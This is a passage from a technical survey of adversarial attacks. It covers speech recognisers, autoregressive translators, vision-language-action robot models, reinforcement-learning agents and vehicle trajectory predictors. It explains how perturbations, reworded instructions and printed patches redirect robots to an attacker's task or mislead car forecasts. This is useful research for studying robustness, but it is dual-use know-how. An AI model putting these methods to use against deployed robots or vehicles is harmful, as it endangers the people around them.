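The attack reached every target. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 decibels below the recording's peak, or about 3% of its amplitude. Each extra character in the target made the perturbation about 0.1 decibels louder.

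Unlike plain PGD, this attack uses the Adam optimiser instead of signed steps, penalises the total size of the perturbation and tightens the limit as it goes. Carlini and Wagner also tried a single signed step, which could cause errors but could not produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first and then levelled off. They did not report testing PGD with many signed steps, so the study does not show whether that would have failed.

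They then improved the loss. If the target is ABCD and the recogniser already outputs ABCX, the CTC loss still falls when the A becomes more certain, although only the X needs to change. Badly wrong pixels cause a similar problem in attacks on segmentation. Carlini and Wagner replaced the CTC loss with a margin for each frame:

Lᵢ = max( highest score of any other symbol − score of the target symbol, 0 )

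The margin falls to zero as soon as the target symbol has the highest score in frame i, so the attack stops optimizing that frame. To use this margin, the attacker must know the alignment, meaning which symbol each frame should produce, and there are too many alignments to try them all. Carlini and Wagner took the alignment from their first successful attack and kept it fixed.

They also gave each frame its own weight, so the attack could push hard only where it needed to. With one weight for the whole phrase, the hardest letter determines how strongly the attack pushes on all the others.

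The new attack reduced the average perturbation from −31 to −38 decibels, cutting its amplitude by more than half. It changed the loss, the alignment and the weights together, so the contribution of each is unclear. Carlini and Wagner could guarantee the result only for greedy decoding, and the attack became less reliable with other decoders. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original but did not match it exactly.

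Some whole targets are easier to reach than others. A perturbation below −45 decibels was enough to make the recogniser output nothing, while filling every frame with a chosen character took a louder one, at −18 decibels. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) criticises another part of the method, the limit on how much the altered recording can differ from the original, which Carlini and Wagner borrowed from earlier attacks.

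### When each token depends on the ones before it

In DeepSpeech, the letter probabilities for a frame do not depend on the letters already chosen. But translation systems, many other speech recognisers and some VLA models produce their output one token at a time, and each choice affects the next. The probability of a whole output is then the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it.

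An attacker usually computes the loss by teacher forcing, which is also how these models are trained. At each position, the attacker gives the model the earlier target tokens, regardless of what the model would have produced, and measures the probability of the next target token. This scores the whole target in one pass and avoids picking tokens, a step that has no useful gradient.

The resulting loss can hide an early mistake. Suppose an attacker wants a 20-token target and has found two perturbations, A and B.

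| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first target token | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Probability of each later target token | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Total loss | 1.11 | 2.11 |
| Result of greedy decoding, if a rival first token has probability 0.60 under A | wrong from the first token | whole target |
| Chance of the whole target if the model picks tokens at random by probability | 33% | 12% |

Perturbation A has about half the loss of B, but it fails under greedy decoding. The model picks the rival first token, so the probabilities of 0.99, which assumed the target's first token, no longer apply. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, A is the better choice, because the total loss is then exactly the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole target.

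In a translation, an early mistake can reverse the meaning. Suppose the target is "Do not open the valve". Once the model has "Do not open", the rest may be easy to predict, so the loss is low on most of the sentence. But if the model starts with "Open", it may well continue with "the valve".

For robot actions, the same loss can also exaggerate a mistake. A VLA model that outputs tokens may divide the range of each movement into 256 steps, with one token for each step. If the target is step 130, the usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of that token. The loss is the same whether the remaining probability is on step 131, which would move the arm almost identically, or on step 255.

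An attacker can detect an early wrong token by letting the model generate freely every few steps of the attack. They can then give more weight to the first wrong token, or use a margin like Carlini and Wagner's, so that tokens already correct stop lowering the loss.

### Why words have no small steps

PGD relies on small changes to the input, which are possible for pixels and sound samples. If the input is text, such as a sentence to translate or an instruction to a robot, the attacker has to replace whole tokens.

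The attacker can compute a gradient for a token's vector, but a point halfway between the vectors for "stove" and "plate" usually doesn't correspond to any token. Suppose the nearest other token is 1 unit away and each PGD step is 0.1 units long. If the attack moves to the nearest token after every step, it always returns to the original token and makes no progress. A step longer than 0.5 units could end closer to another token, but the gradient at the original token may not predict well how the loss changes that far away.

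Attackers can instead use the gradient to shortlist replacement words, then run the model on each candidate to see which works best. This requires many more model runs per change.

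## Why do attacks tuned on recorded data fail once the system acts?

A robot's wrong move changes what its camera sees next, whereas a speech recognizer's wrong transcript doesn't change the recording. An attacker who tunes a perturbation on recorded frames may therefore be using images that the robot will never see under attack. This can determine whether the attack works if the attacker wants the robot to complete a different task, but it hardly matters if the attacker only wants the original task to fail.

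### How a small miss spoils the recorded targets

In the earlier robot example, the user wants a bowl on the stove and the attacker wants it on the plate. The attacker can first give the model the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", without any perturbation, and record a successful rollout. The recording pairs each camera frame with the model's action. The attacker then uses PGD to find a shared perturbation that makes the model produce the same actions on the same frames when given the user's instruction instead.

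In the recording, the gripper moves right 2 cm in each of five steps, reaches the bowl 10 cm away, and then goes down. Suppose the perturbation makes each move 10% too short. After five steps, the gripper is at 9 cm, and the camera shows a view that isn't in the recording, so the attacker has never tested the perturbation on it. The recorded target for the sixth step is also wrong, because reproducing it exactly would lower the gripper 1 cm short of the bowl.

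If the perturbation reproduced every recorded action exactly, and the robot and the scene behaved the same way each time, the attacked robot would follow the recorded trajectory. More PGD steps can reduce the error in matching those actions, but they don't optimize the perturbation to bring the robot back on course after whatever error remains.

This problem is well known in robot imitation learning. A network that copies recorded demonstrations makes small errors, drifts into situations the demonstrations don't cover, and then makes larger errors. A standard remedy called DAgger lets the network act, then asks an expert for the right action in each situation the network reached. Two 2026 attacks on VLA models apply this idea with the attacked model as the expert.

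### How errors build up over a rollout

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* bounds how far an attacked robot can end up from one that achieves the attacker's goal. It compares two rollouts with the same starting state. In the reference rollout, a controller u* picks actions that achieve the goal. In the other, the attacked model picks the actions.

Let Dₖ be the distance between the two states after k steps. Let εₖ be the difference between the action that the attacked model chooses at step k and the action that u* would choose in the same state. This is the state that the attacked robot has actually reached, which may be absent from any recording. (In this bound, εₖ is an error in an action, not the perturbation budget, and α is a growth factor, not PGD's step size.)

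The derivation assumes that small changes have limited effects. If the state changes by 1 unit, the next state changes by at most L_s. If the action changes by 1 unit, the next state changes by at most L_u. If the state changes by 1 unit, the action u* outputs changes by at most L_*.

The actions in the two rollouts differ for two reasons. The attacked model departs from u*, which contributes εₖ, and the two robots are in different states, which contributes at most L_* · Dₖ. Therefore

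Dₖ₊₁ ≤ L_s · Dₖ + L_u · (εₖ + L_* · Dₖ) = α · Dₖ + L_u · εₖ, with α = L_s + L_u · L_*

Each step multiplies the existing deviation by up to α and adds a new error. The robots start together, so D₀ = 0. After one step the deviation is at most L_u · ε₀, after two it is at most L_u · (α · ε₀ + ε₁), and after K steps

D_K ≤ L_u · Σₖ α^(K−1−k) · εₖ

where k runs from 0 to K − 1. The table shows the bound for an error of 0.01 at each of 50 steps, with L_u = 1.

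| Growth factor α | Bound on the final deviation | Share from the first step's error | Share from the last step's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.00006 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 | 1.07 | 0.01 |

The same error at each step can be harmless or can make the attack fail, depending on α. The attack is certain to succeed if the bound is smaller than the target's margin for error, such as how far the bowl can be from the centre of the plate and still count as on it.

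The bound can guarantee success, but it can't prove that an attack will fail, and it is often very loose. Suppose a gripper covers 20% of the remaining distance to its goal at each step, and an attack adds an error of 0.01 every time. The existing deviation shrinks by 20% before each new error is added, so it never exceeds 0.05. But with L_s = 1, L_u = 1 and L_* = 0.2, α is 1.2 and the bound after 50 steps is about 455. The bound is so large because its derivation treats the controller's corrections as if they increased the deviation.

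Contact with objects is a separate difficulty because a tiny change in state can have a large effect. A gripper that is a few millimetres off may miss the bowl completely, so no modest L_s applies. The paper therefore treats its assumptions as local and notes that an attack can succeed even when they do not hold.

### Testing an attack on the states it creates

The redirection attack changes only the wording of the instruction, so it searches over text instead of using PGD. The search starts with one rollout under the user's instruction and one under the attacker's. For every frame, it computes the unmodified model's actions under each instruction. It then scores each candidate wording by how much closer the resulting actions are to those for the attacker's instruction.

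The most promising candidates then control the robot in complete rollouts, up to 16 per iteration. Frames from some of these rollouts, including failed ones, are given new labels and added to the scoring set. Later candidates are therefore scored on situations that earlier attacks created.

On LIBERO, the attack made the robot complete the attacker's task and fail the user's in 82.8% to 97.5% of episodes, depending on the model. The rate was above 90% for seven of the nine models. The successful wordings typically differed from the original by two to five characters, so a system that cleans up instructions first would remove many of them.

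These rates cover only episodes in which the model could do both tasks when asked directly. OpenVLA, for example, completed the attacker's task in 69.4% of cases when given the attacker's instruction directly. The search also tested each wording in the same scene and starting state it was built in, so the rates do not measure how well a wording would work in a new layout.

Adding frames from attacked rollouts raised the attack's success rate by about 16 to 40 percentage points in an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. For the π0.5 model on one group of LIBERO tasks, the full method succeeded in 95.1% of episodes, while two versions that never added those frames succeeded in 54.8% and 79.3%. Random changes succeeded in 11.7%.

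The reported savings in model queries are harder to trust. The full method reportedly needed 41.6 queries per success, compared with 238.7 for a search on fixed frames. But under the paper's counting rule, labelling one frame for this model takes six queries, so labelling seven frames would take 42, more than the full method's reported total.

### How TRACO refreshes the targets

*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (October 2026) applies the same idea to images, where PGD does work. Its attack, TRACO, produces one shared perturbation for each pair of tasks, the user's and the attacker's. Each round has four stages:

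1. Run the robot with the user's instruction and the current perturbation. Save the states it reaches and a clean camera image of each.
2. Select some of these states.
3. For each selected state, give the model the clean image and the attacker's instruction. Its output becomes the new target.
4. Take a series of PGD steps that bring the model's output for the perturbed image and the user's instruction closer to these targets.

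In the earlier example, with the gripper at 9 cm, TRACO would query the model for an action from that position as if the task were to put the bowl on the plate. A capable model would move the gripper another centimetre to the right, and this action would replace the outdated target.

The fourth stage is ordinary targeted PGD, with the selected states and their targets fixed. For changes to the whole image, the budget is 8/255, the step size is 1/255, and each of up to 15 rounds has 30 steps. TRACO keeps PGD's update rule but changes the data it works on.

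### Working where progress stalls

When actions share one perturbation, an update that improves a later action can spoil an earlier one. An attack can also lower its average error by improving the actions that place a bowl, even if the robot never grasps it. TRACO therefore selects states based on progress through the attacker's task.

TRACO compares each attacked rollout with a successful rollout of the attacker's task at a series of checkpoints. The robot passes a checkpoint if its gripper is within 4 cm of the reference position. The frontier is the last checkpoint before the first failure. If the robot passes the first three checkpoints, fails the fourth and passes the fifth, the frontier is the third. TRACO then selects the states at the first three checkpoints and ignores everything later.

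The loss treats the frontier and the earlier checkpoints as separate groups:

L = ½ · (F² + P²)

F is the average error at the frontier states of all the rollouts, and P is the average error at the checkpoints before them. The gradient of this loss is F · ∇F + P · ∇P, so each group's weight equals its current error. If F is 0.4 and P is 0.1, the frontier gets four times the weight of the earlier checkpoints. If an update then damages the earlier behaviour, P rises and the earlier checkpoints gain weight. CosPGD weights pixels similarly in targeted attacks.

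After each round, TRACO counts how many rollouts completed the attacker's task, and it returns the perturbation with the highest count. It stops early if every rollout succeeds.

### How much the rollouts add

The TRACO team compared their attack with Action Attack, which matches actions from recorded rollouts of the attacker's task and runs for 8,000 updates. They used five VLA models and five pairs of LIBERO tasks. In one pair, the user asks the robot to put cream cheese in a bowl, and the attacker wants it to turn on the stove. They built each perturbation on ten layouts of the scene, then tested it on those layouts and ten new ones, with five rollouts per layout. The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task.

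| Model | Action Attack, seen layouts | TRACO, seen layouts | Action Attack, new layouts | TRACO, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 54.8% | 89.2% | 45.6% | 79.6% |
| GR00T | 63.2% | 96.4% | 60.0% | 93.6% |
| LangForce | 76.4% | 89.6% | 77.6% | 81.6% |
| FAST | 11.6% | 56.8% | 8.8% | 45.2% |
| OFT | 28.4% | 94.0% | 24.0% | 79.6% |
| Average | 46.9% | 85.2% | 43.2% | 75.9% |

Attacks using recorded targets redirected the robot in nearly half of the rollouts, and in about three quarters on LangForce, while random noise almost never did. An attack tuned on recorded data can therefore make a robot complete a chosen task, but its success rate varies widely between models.

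TRACO's advantage comes only partly from fresh targets. An ablation on the PI model separated the effects of its components, for both whole-image perturbations and patches. The two simpler versions chose states at random.

| Version | Whole image, seen | Whole image, new | Patch, seen | Patch, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed targets | 43.6% | 35.2% | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| Refreshed targets | 58.4% | 54.8% | 64.8% | 62.4% |
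| Refreshed targets, states chosen by progress | 89.2% | 79.6% | 69.6% | 67.2% |

For whole-image perturbations on seen layouts, refreshing the targets gained 14.8 percentage points, and choosing states by progress gained another 30.8. For patches, refreshing the targets gained more, at 14.4 points, and choosing states by progress added 4.8. The team did not test progress-based selection with fixed targets, so it is unclear how much the selection would help on its own.

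Other measurements fit the intended explanation. Refreshing the targets reduced the model's average action error by 30% on frames from attacked rollouts. Selecting states by progress made the attack more likely to build on earlier gains. The robot got further from one round to the next in 61.6% of cases, compared with 27.5% when the attack chose states at random, and lost ground in 7.7%, compared with 21.9%.

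DAgger keeps the states from every round. When the team did the same, with random selection, success on seen layouts fell from 58.4% to 36.4%, which is lower than with targets that never changed. The team suggests this happened because earlier perturbations led to states that the current one no longer reaches.

The redirection attack also keeps old frames but works well, possibly because it uses them only to rank candidates, which it then tests in real rollouts. TRACO, by contrast, would have to find a single gradient step that suits all the stored states.

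TRACO also depends on its settings. Raising the checkpoint tolerance from 1 to 4 cm improved the results, but 16 cm made the attack much worse on new layouts because the robot could pass checkpoints while far off course. For PI, which generates its actions by flow matching, success on seen layouts ranged from 87.2% to 95.2%, depending on the internal steps at which velocities were compared.

### Where TRACO helps less

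The gains were smaller when the attacker could change only a patch covering about 3.5% of the image. Average success rose from 46.6% to 53.5% on seen layouts and from 46.2% to 50.6% on new ones. On OFT, TRACO did worse than recorded targets, succeeding in 19.2% of rollouts against 23.6% on seen layouts and 18.0% against 23.2% on new ones. Each OFT figure comes from 250 rollouts, so the difference on seen layouts is 11 rollouts.

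The team does not explain the OFT result, but warns that refreshed targets are of little use if the model cannot continue the attacker's task from the states it has reached. The whole-image version reached 94.0% on the same model, so OFT could recover from at least some disturbed states. A patch may lead the robot into states that are harder to recover from.

The choice of loss can matter more than the rollouts. InstructVLA, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, was hard to redirect with a patch that matched only its actions. With this approach, Action Attack succeeded in 8.8% of rollouts on seen layouts and 9.6% on new ones. Adding TRACO raised the first rate to 12.8% but lowered the second to 7.2%. TRAP, an attack that also matches the written reasoning, succeeded in 64.0% of rollouts on seen layouts without TRACO and 72.8% with it.

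These patches were also sensitive to the user's wording. Rephrasing the instruction reduced the success rate of TRAP with TRACO from 72.8% to 19.6%, while whole-image perturbations on LIBERO still succeeded 81.2% of the time after rephrasing. The InstructVLA patches never succeeded more than 12% of the time on another version of the model.

The team also tried printed patches on a real robot arm. The user asked for a toy bee, and the attacker wanted the arm to pick up a watch. TRACO's patch succeeded in 8 of 15 trials and Action Attack's in 4 of 15. With so few trials, two equally good patches would differ by this much about one time in four.

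TRACO took less time to run than Action Attack, which was tuned on recorded data. On one graphics processor, TRACO built a whole-image perturbation for PI in about 89 minutes per task, including 39 minutes of rollouts. Action Attack took about 396 minutes, partly because it was set to run a fixed 8,000 updates. For InstructVLA, TRACO took 353 minutes and TRAP took 513.

TRACO's main drawback is that it needed about 50 rollouts per task, so an attacker who has the weights but no suitable simulator or robot could not use it. It also measures progress only by the gripper's position, so a gripper that missed the bowl could follow the right path empty and still pass every checkpoint.

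Both the redirection attack and TRACO use tasks the model can already do when asked. Li and colleagues argue that tampering with the training data works better for precise control, because it can teach a model actions beyond its original abilities.

### Attacks that plan ahead

Researchers who attack reinforcement-learning agents ran into the closed-loop problem years earlier. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximize its reward. The simplest attack applies the fast gradient sign method to every frame separately. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) call this the uniform attack in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* and object that it ignores how an agent's actions affect its later observations.

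Using PGD instead of a single gradient step would make each perturbation stronger, but the attack would still ignore later consequences. Suppose one wrong action loses the agent 1 point immediately, while another loses nothing now but leads to a loss of 100 points three time steps later. An attacker who looks only at the current time step would choose the first action.

Lin and colleagues proposed the enchanting attack, which lures an agent to a chosen state. A network trained on video predicts what the screen will show after a given sequence of actions. The attack samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the chosen state, and samples new sequences similar to those. It then perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence. After that action, it plans again from the agent's new state, so the attack can still succeed if one perturbation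 fails.

The enchanting attack reached the chosen state more than 70% of the time in tests on Atari games. These games have only a few actions, so each step resembles a targeted attack on a classifier. The attacker also computes a new perturbation for every frame, whereas TRACO has to find one that works throughout. But TRACO needs no separate planner, because the model's response to the attacker's instruction supplies the next move.

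Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, treat the attack itself as a reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker sees the true state s and chooses a false observation â to show the agent. The attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. If the agent's policy π stays fixed, the chance that the next state is s′ is

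p̂(s′ | s, â) = Σₐ π(a | â) · p(s′ | s, a)

Here π(a | â) is the probability that the agent takes action a after seeing â, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads from the true state s to s′. The agent is part of the environment from the attacker's side. The best attack is therefore the best policy in this new problem, and the attacker can search for it with standard reinforcement-learning methods.

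In one demonstration, an agent on a grid looks up each move in an exact table instead of using a neural network. The attacker can shift the agent's reported position by only one square, but the best attack makes the agent hit a trap repeatedly. PGD could not be used here because a table has no gradient. The agent is vulnerable because it plans as if it always knows where it is.

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network as the attacker. On two simulated walking robots, a strong earlier attack made the robots stop, leaving them with less than a tenth of their usual reward. The trained attacker made them walk backwards and collect a large negative reward. Training the attacker does not require the agent's weights, but it requires running the agent many times and is not guaranteed to find the best attack.

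Attacks can also combine planning with gradients. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced PA-AD, an attack that learns from rollouts and uses knowledge of the agent's network. It reduced rewards more than Zhang and colleagues' attack in most tests on simulated robots. The advantage was especially clear on Ant, a four-legged robot whose many state dimensions make purely trial-and-error attacks less efficient.

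### When recorded frames are enough

An attacker who only wants a robot to fail can succeed with very little recorded data. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, optimised a patch on the first 10 to 40 frames of a rollout and left it in place for the rest, which could last up to 520 steps. The loss trains the patch to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to push the arm into sharper turns.

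On average across the four groups of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA failed in 81.0% of rollouts with 30 frames and 58.7% with ten. On a real robot arm, a printed patch cut the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

The LIBERO figures overstate the attack's effect because they include tasks that the model would have failed anyway. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that OpenVLA failed 46% of the longest LIBERO tasks without any attack. Wang and colleagues' patch raised its failure rate on such tasks to 86.6%.

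Tuning on recorded frames works here because a push in almost any direction does damage, wherever the gripper is. The loss also matters. An earlier patch attack, tuned on the same 30 frames with a different loss, caused only brief deviations, and the robot usually recovered.

### Early steps or late ones?

The tracking bound suggests that a targeted attacker should concentrate on the early steps. With α = 1.1 and equal errors at every step, the first 10 of 50 steps account for 62% of the bound. The redirection attack therefore gives extra weight to early frames, and also to frames where the two instructions require different actions.

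In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do the opposite and give later steps more weight. They optimised the texture of a small ball so that robot arms fail when it is in view. One term in their loss measures how far the gripper strays from its normal path, and weights step t of T by exp(αt/T), where α now sets how quickly the weight grows. If α is 2, the last step counts about seven times as much as the first. They reason that robots need the most precision near the end of a task.

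The ball reduced average success rates by 31 to 40 percentage points. Without the path term, the reduction was 6 to 13 points smaller. But this comparison removed the whole term, so it does not show whether the late weighting helped. The attack avoids the problem with recorded data because it estimates each gradient from the outcomes of two complete runs with slightly different textures.

The two kinds of advice suit different goals. A targeted attack has to get the early steps right first, because a robot that has failed to grasp the bowl cannot put it on the plate the attacker chose. An attacker who only wants the task to fail has to worry about the robot recovering. Wang and colleagues found that short, tightly constrained tasks were harder to disrupt because the robot could correct small deviations before the end. When errors fade like this, late ones matter more. With α = 0.9, an error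 at the last of 50 steps counts about 175 times as much as the same error at the first.

An attacker can also choose when to attack based on the situation rather than the elapsed time. In the video game Pong, a wrong move matters when the ball is close to the paddle and makes no difference when it is far away. Lin and colleagues detected such moments by comparing the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions, and attacked only when the gap was large. Across five Atari games, this reduced the reward as much as attacking every frame, while perturbing about a quarter as many frames. TRACO's frontier also adapts, starting near the beginning of the task and moving later as the robot gets further.

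## Why is a limit on each point the wrong limit for a path of motion?

A self-driving car forecasts where nearby vehicles will go from where they have just been, so an attacker can give its network an adversarial input by driving a slightly unusual path. PGD can compute such a path, but a real vehicle must be able to drive it. Limiting how far each point can move does not ensure this, because whether a vehicle can drive a path depends on how its position changes from one point to the next.

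### How driving can mislead a forecast

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tests attacks on three prediction networks, using three sets of recorded traffic. In nuScenes, which covers city driving, a network receives a vehicle's last four positions, half a second apart, and predicts the next twelve. In Apolloscape, which also covers city driving, it receives six positions and predicts six. In NGSIM, which covers highways, it receives 15 positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and predicts the next 25.

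In one example, another car drives straight ahead beside the self-driving car. The attack moves each of the other car's positions by at most half a metre, and the network then predicts a lane change. The average predicted drift to the left grows from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. Under the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the self-driving car would respond by braking at 12 m/s², harder than the software allows in normal driving.

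Most of these studies report the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over the whole forecast.

Zhang and colleagues based their default limit of one metre per position on the width of a lane. A lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a car about 1.7, so a car in the middle of its lane can move one metre to either side without leaving it.

### What a limit on each point lets through

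Suppose a network receives positions every 0.1 seconds, and the attacker may move each one by 0.1 metres. The attacker shifts three positions in a row by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 metres. Every shift is within the limit, but together they add an acceleration of

(0.1 − 2 × (−0.1) + 0.1) / 0.1² = 40 m/s²

A top sports car manages only about 10 m/s² (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022, *AdvDO*). If the positions were 0.5 seconds apart, the same shifts would add 1.6 m/s², which any car can manage. The 0.1-metre limit allows the shifts at either spacing.

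A limit of 0.1 metres on each point also forbids easy manoeuvres. A car can drift one metre sideways over three seconds with a sideways acceleration of only 0.44 m/s², but its later positions would be far outside the limit. Raising the limit to one metre would allow the drift, but with points 0.1 seconds apart, it would also allow zigzags that need an acceleration of 400 m/s².

A limit on acceleration separates the two cases better. For shifts along a straight line, it has the form

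|δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁| ≤ A · Δt²

where δₜ is the shift at time t, Δt is the interval between positions and A is the most acceleration that the attacker may add. Each condition links three neighbouring shifts, so the projection step of PGD can no longer clip every number separately. Correcting one position changes the acceleration at the positions on either side of it.

### Shrinking the change until a car can drive it

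Zhang and colleagues kept the one-metre limit and added limits on speed, forward and sideways acceleration, and how fast the acceleration changes. Each quantity had to stay within three standard deviations of its average in the dataset. Before each gradient update, the attack multiplies the whole perturbation by the largest factor θ between 0 and 1 that satisfies every limit. It then runs the network on the altered path, computes the loss and updates the perturbation.

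This always produces an allowed path if the original path was allowed, since θ can fall to zero. But if the changed path breaks a limit at just one moment, the changes shrink everywhere. Suppose positions are 0.5 seconds apart, the car drives at a steady speed, and the attacker may add at most 2 m/s² of acceleration. The attacker's five shifts include a sudden return to the original path at the end. The table compares ways of repairing these shifts, counting only accelerations within the five points.

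| Repair | Shifts in metres | Largest added acceleration | Distance from the original perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0 | 4 m/s² | 0 |
| One factor for all points | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0 | 2 m/s² | 0.55 |
| A separate factor for each point | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.55, 0 | 2 m/s² | 0.25 |
| Nearest allowed perturbation | 0.20, 0.40, 0.68, 0.63, 0.08 | 2 m/s² | 0.20 |

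The single factor θ halves the first three shifts even though they cause no trouble. A true projection, which PGD would normally use, changes only the points around the sudden return. If a car were already braking at the limit, even a tiny change that made it brake harder at that moment would force θ to zero and erase the whole perturbation.

The attack still raised the average error by 167% and the error at the last point by 150% over ten combinations of network and dataset, with 100 scenes from each dataset. On Apolloscape, the average error rose by 239% with the one-metre limit and by 86% when each position could move only 0.2 metres. Making one path mislead every forecast over three seconds was harder than misleading a single forecast, but the average error still rose by 142%.

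A search without gradients did about as well as PGD. An attack on a single Apolloscape forecast changes only six positions, or twelve numbers, far fewer than an attack on an image does. The motion limits narrow the search further.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (Tan, Wang and Kantaros, 2022) uses similar limits for a harder goal. Its attack, TA4TP, tries to make the network predict one particular path. It minimises the distance between the predicted and chosen positions, giving later positions more weight. After each update, it shrinks the perturbation at each point that breaks a limit, using a separate factor for each point. This keeps more of the perturbation than shrinking every point by the same factor, but moving one point can push a neighbour's acceleration over the limit.

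The table shows how far the chosen path was from the true one and how closely the prediction matched the chosen path. The last column gives more weight to later points, so the two distances are not exactly comparable.

| Network and dataset | Chosen path to true path | Prediction to chosen path |
|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 2.36 m | 0.14 m |
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 1.53 m | 0.11 m |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 2.70 m | 0.28 m |
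| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 0.94 m | 0.03 m |

A gradient attack can therefore closely match a structured target. One likely reason is that a forecast tends to continue the recent motion, so once the attacker has changed the predicted speed and direction, most of the later points follow. Tan and colleagues also show a failure in which the target path required a much higher speed than the car's actual speed. No perturbation within their tight limits brought the prediction close to that path, so they had to relax the limits.

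### Perturbing the controls

Limits from a dataset can be too loose, because recorded positions contain errors. Cao and colleagues point out that the largest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a sports car can reach. Their attack, AdvDO, perturbs a vehicle's acceleration and steering instead of its positions. It calculates the path from these controls with a simple vehicle model. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) write a version of it as

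vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜ · Δt

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ · κₜ · Δt

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ₊₁ · cos θₜ₊₁ · Δt

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + vₜ₊₁ · sin θₜ₊₁ · Δt

Here v is the speed, a the acceleration, x and y the position, and θ the heading (no longer the shrinking factor). The curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the turn, so it is zero on a straight road.

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s, with 0.5 seconds between positions. Adding 1 m/s² of acceleration for one step raises its speed by 0.5 m/s. The car is then 0.25 metres ahead of its original path after that step, 0.5 metres after the next, and so on. Increasing the curvature of its path by 0.01 per metre for one step turns the car by about three degrees, after which it moves sideways about 0.25 metres per step. Small changes to the controls can therefore produce the smooth drift that a limit on each position rules out, while a zigzag would need large ones.

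PGD works well with this description because each control has its own upper and lower limit, so the projection is again simple clipping. The vehicle model passes gradients from the predicted path back to the controls. The attacker repeats the same gradient step and projection, but applies them to the controls instead of the points on the path.

These limits can still allow turns that an ordinary car cannot make. The sideways acceleration in a turn is v²κ, where v is speed and κ is curvature, so the grip a car needs depends on its speed as well as its steering. Schumann and colleagues allow a curvature of up to 0.2 per metre, which requires 5 m/s² at 5 m/s but 20 m/s² at 10 m/s, more than ordinary tyres can provide. The average curvature in their attacks was only about 0.006 per metre, so the paths they found were mostly gentle.

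### How much of the attack survives

Positions half a second apart are too sparse for a good estimate of acceleration, so AdvDO first reconstructs a denser path that passes through them and stays within the limits of a real vehicle. It then runs 30 steps of PGD on the controls. The loss rewards prediction errors and penalises paths that come close to other vehicles, stray more than about a metre from the original or break the vehicle's limits.

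Cao and colleagues tested two networks, with and without a road map as input, on 150 nuScenes scenes. They also ran Zhang and colleagues' method in its original form and with the limits of a real vehicle. The table gives the average error in metres. One version of AdvDO keeps the vehicle's current position and motion unchanged, while the other fixes only its state at the start of the observed path.

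| Network | No attack | Zhang's method | Zhang's method, real limits | AdvDO, current state fixed | AdvDO, starting state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer, no map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++, map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++, no map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

Zhang and colleagues' shrinking method had almost no effect under real vehicle limits, but it mostly missed harmful paths that a car could drive. AdvDO found such paths, and its stricter version raised the average error by 15% to 32%, while its freer version raised it by 70% to 85%. (The paper's headline figure is an increase of more than 50%.) The shrinking method's weak result therefore does not by itself show that impossible motion caused most of the damage. Part of AdvDO's advantage may come from its looser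 distance rule, which penalises large departures from the original path instead of forbidding them.

The difference between the two versions of AdvDO also matters. If the attack can change a car's current speed by 0.5 m/s, a network that correctly continues at the new speed will be three metres off the original path after six seconds. The measured error would then include the real change in the car's motion as well as any mistake by the network.

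The altered paths also affected driving decisions in simulation. A simple rule-based planner that replanned every half second collided in 12 of 150 scenes. A more flexible planner collided in 7 and left the road in 23. The paper lists no counts for the same planners without the attack, so it is unclear how much the attack increased these failures. The other vehicles replayed recorded paths, so they could not react to the self-driving car.

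### Rebuilding a path that a car can follow

Another remedy is to apply the limits on motion only after running PGD. *SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts PGD from 20 random perturbations and limits only how far each position can move, to one metre. It then simulates a car that tries to follow the most damaging path using pure pursuit, a standard steering method.

At each moment, the simulated car aims at a point ahead on the path. The distance to this point is p = 2v, or two seconds of travel at the average speed v. If the point lies a distance d to one side of the car's heading, the car needs a curvature of

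κ = 2d / p²

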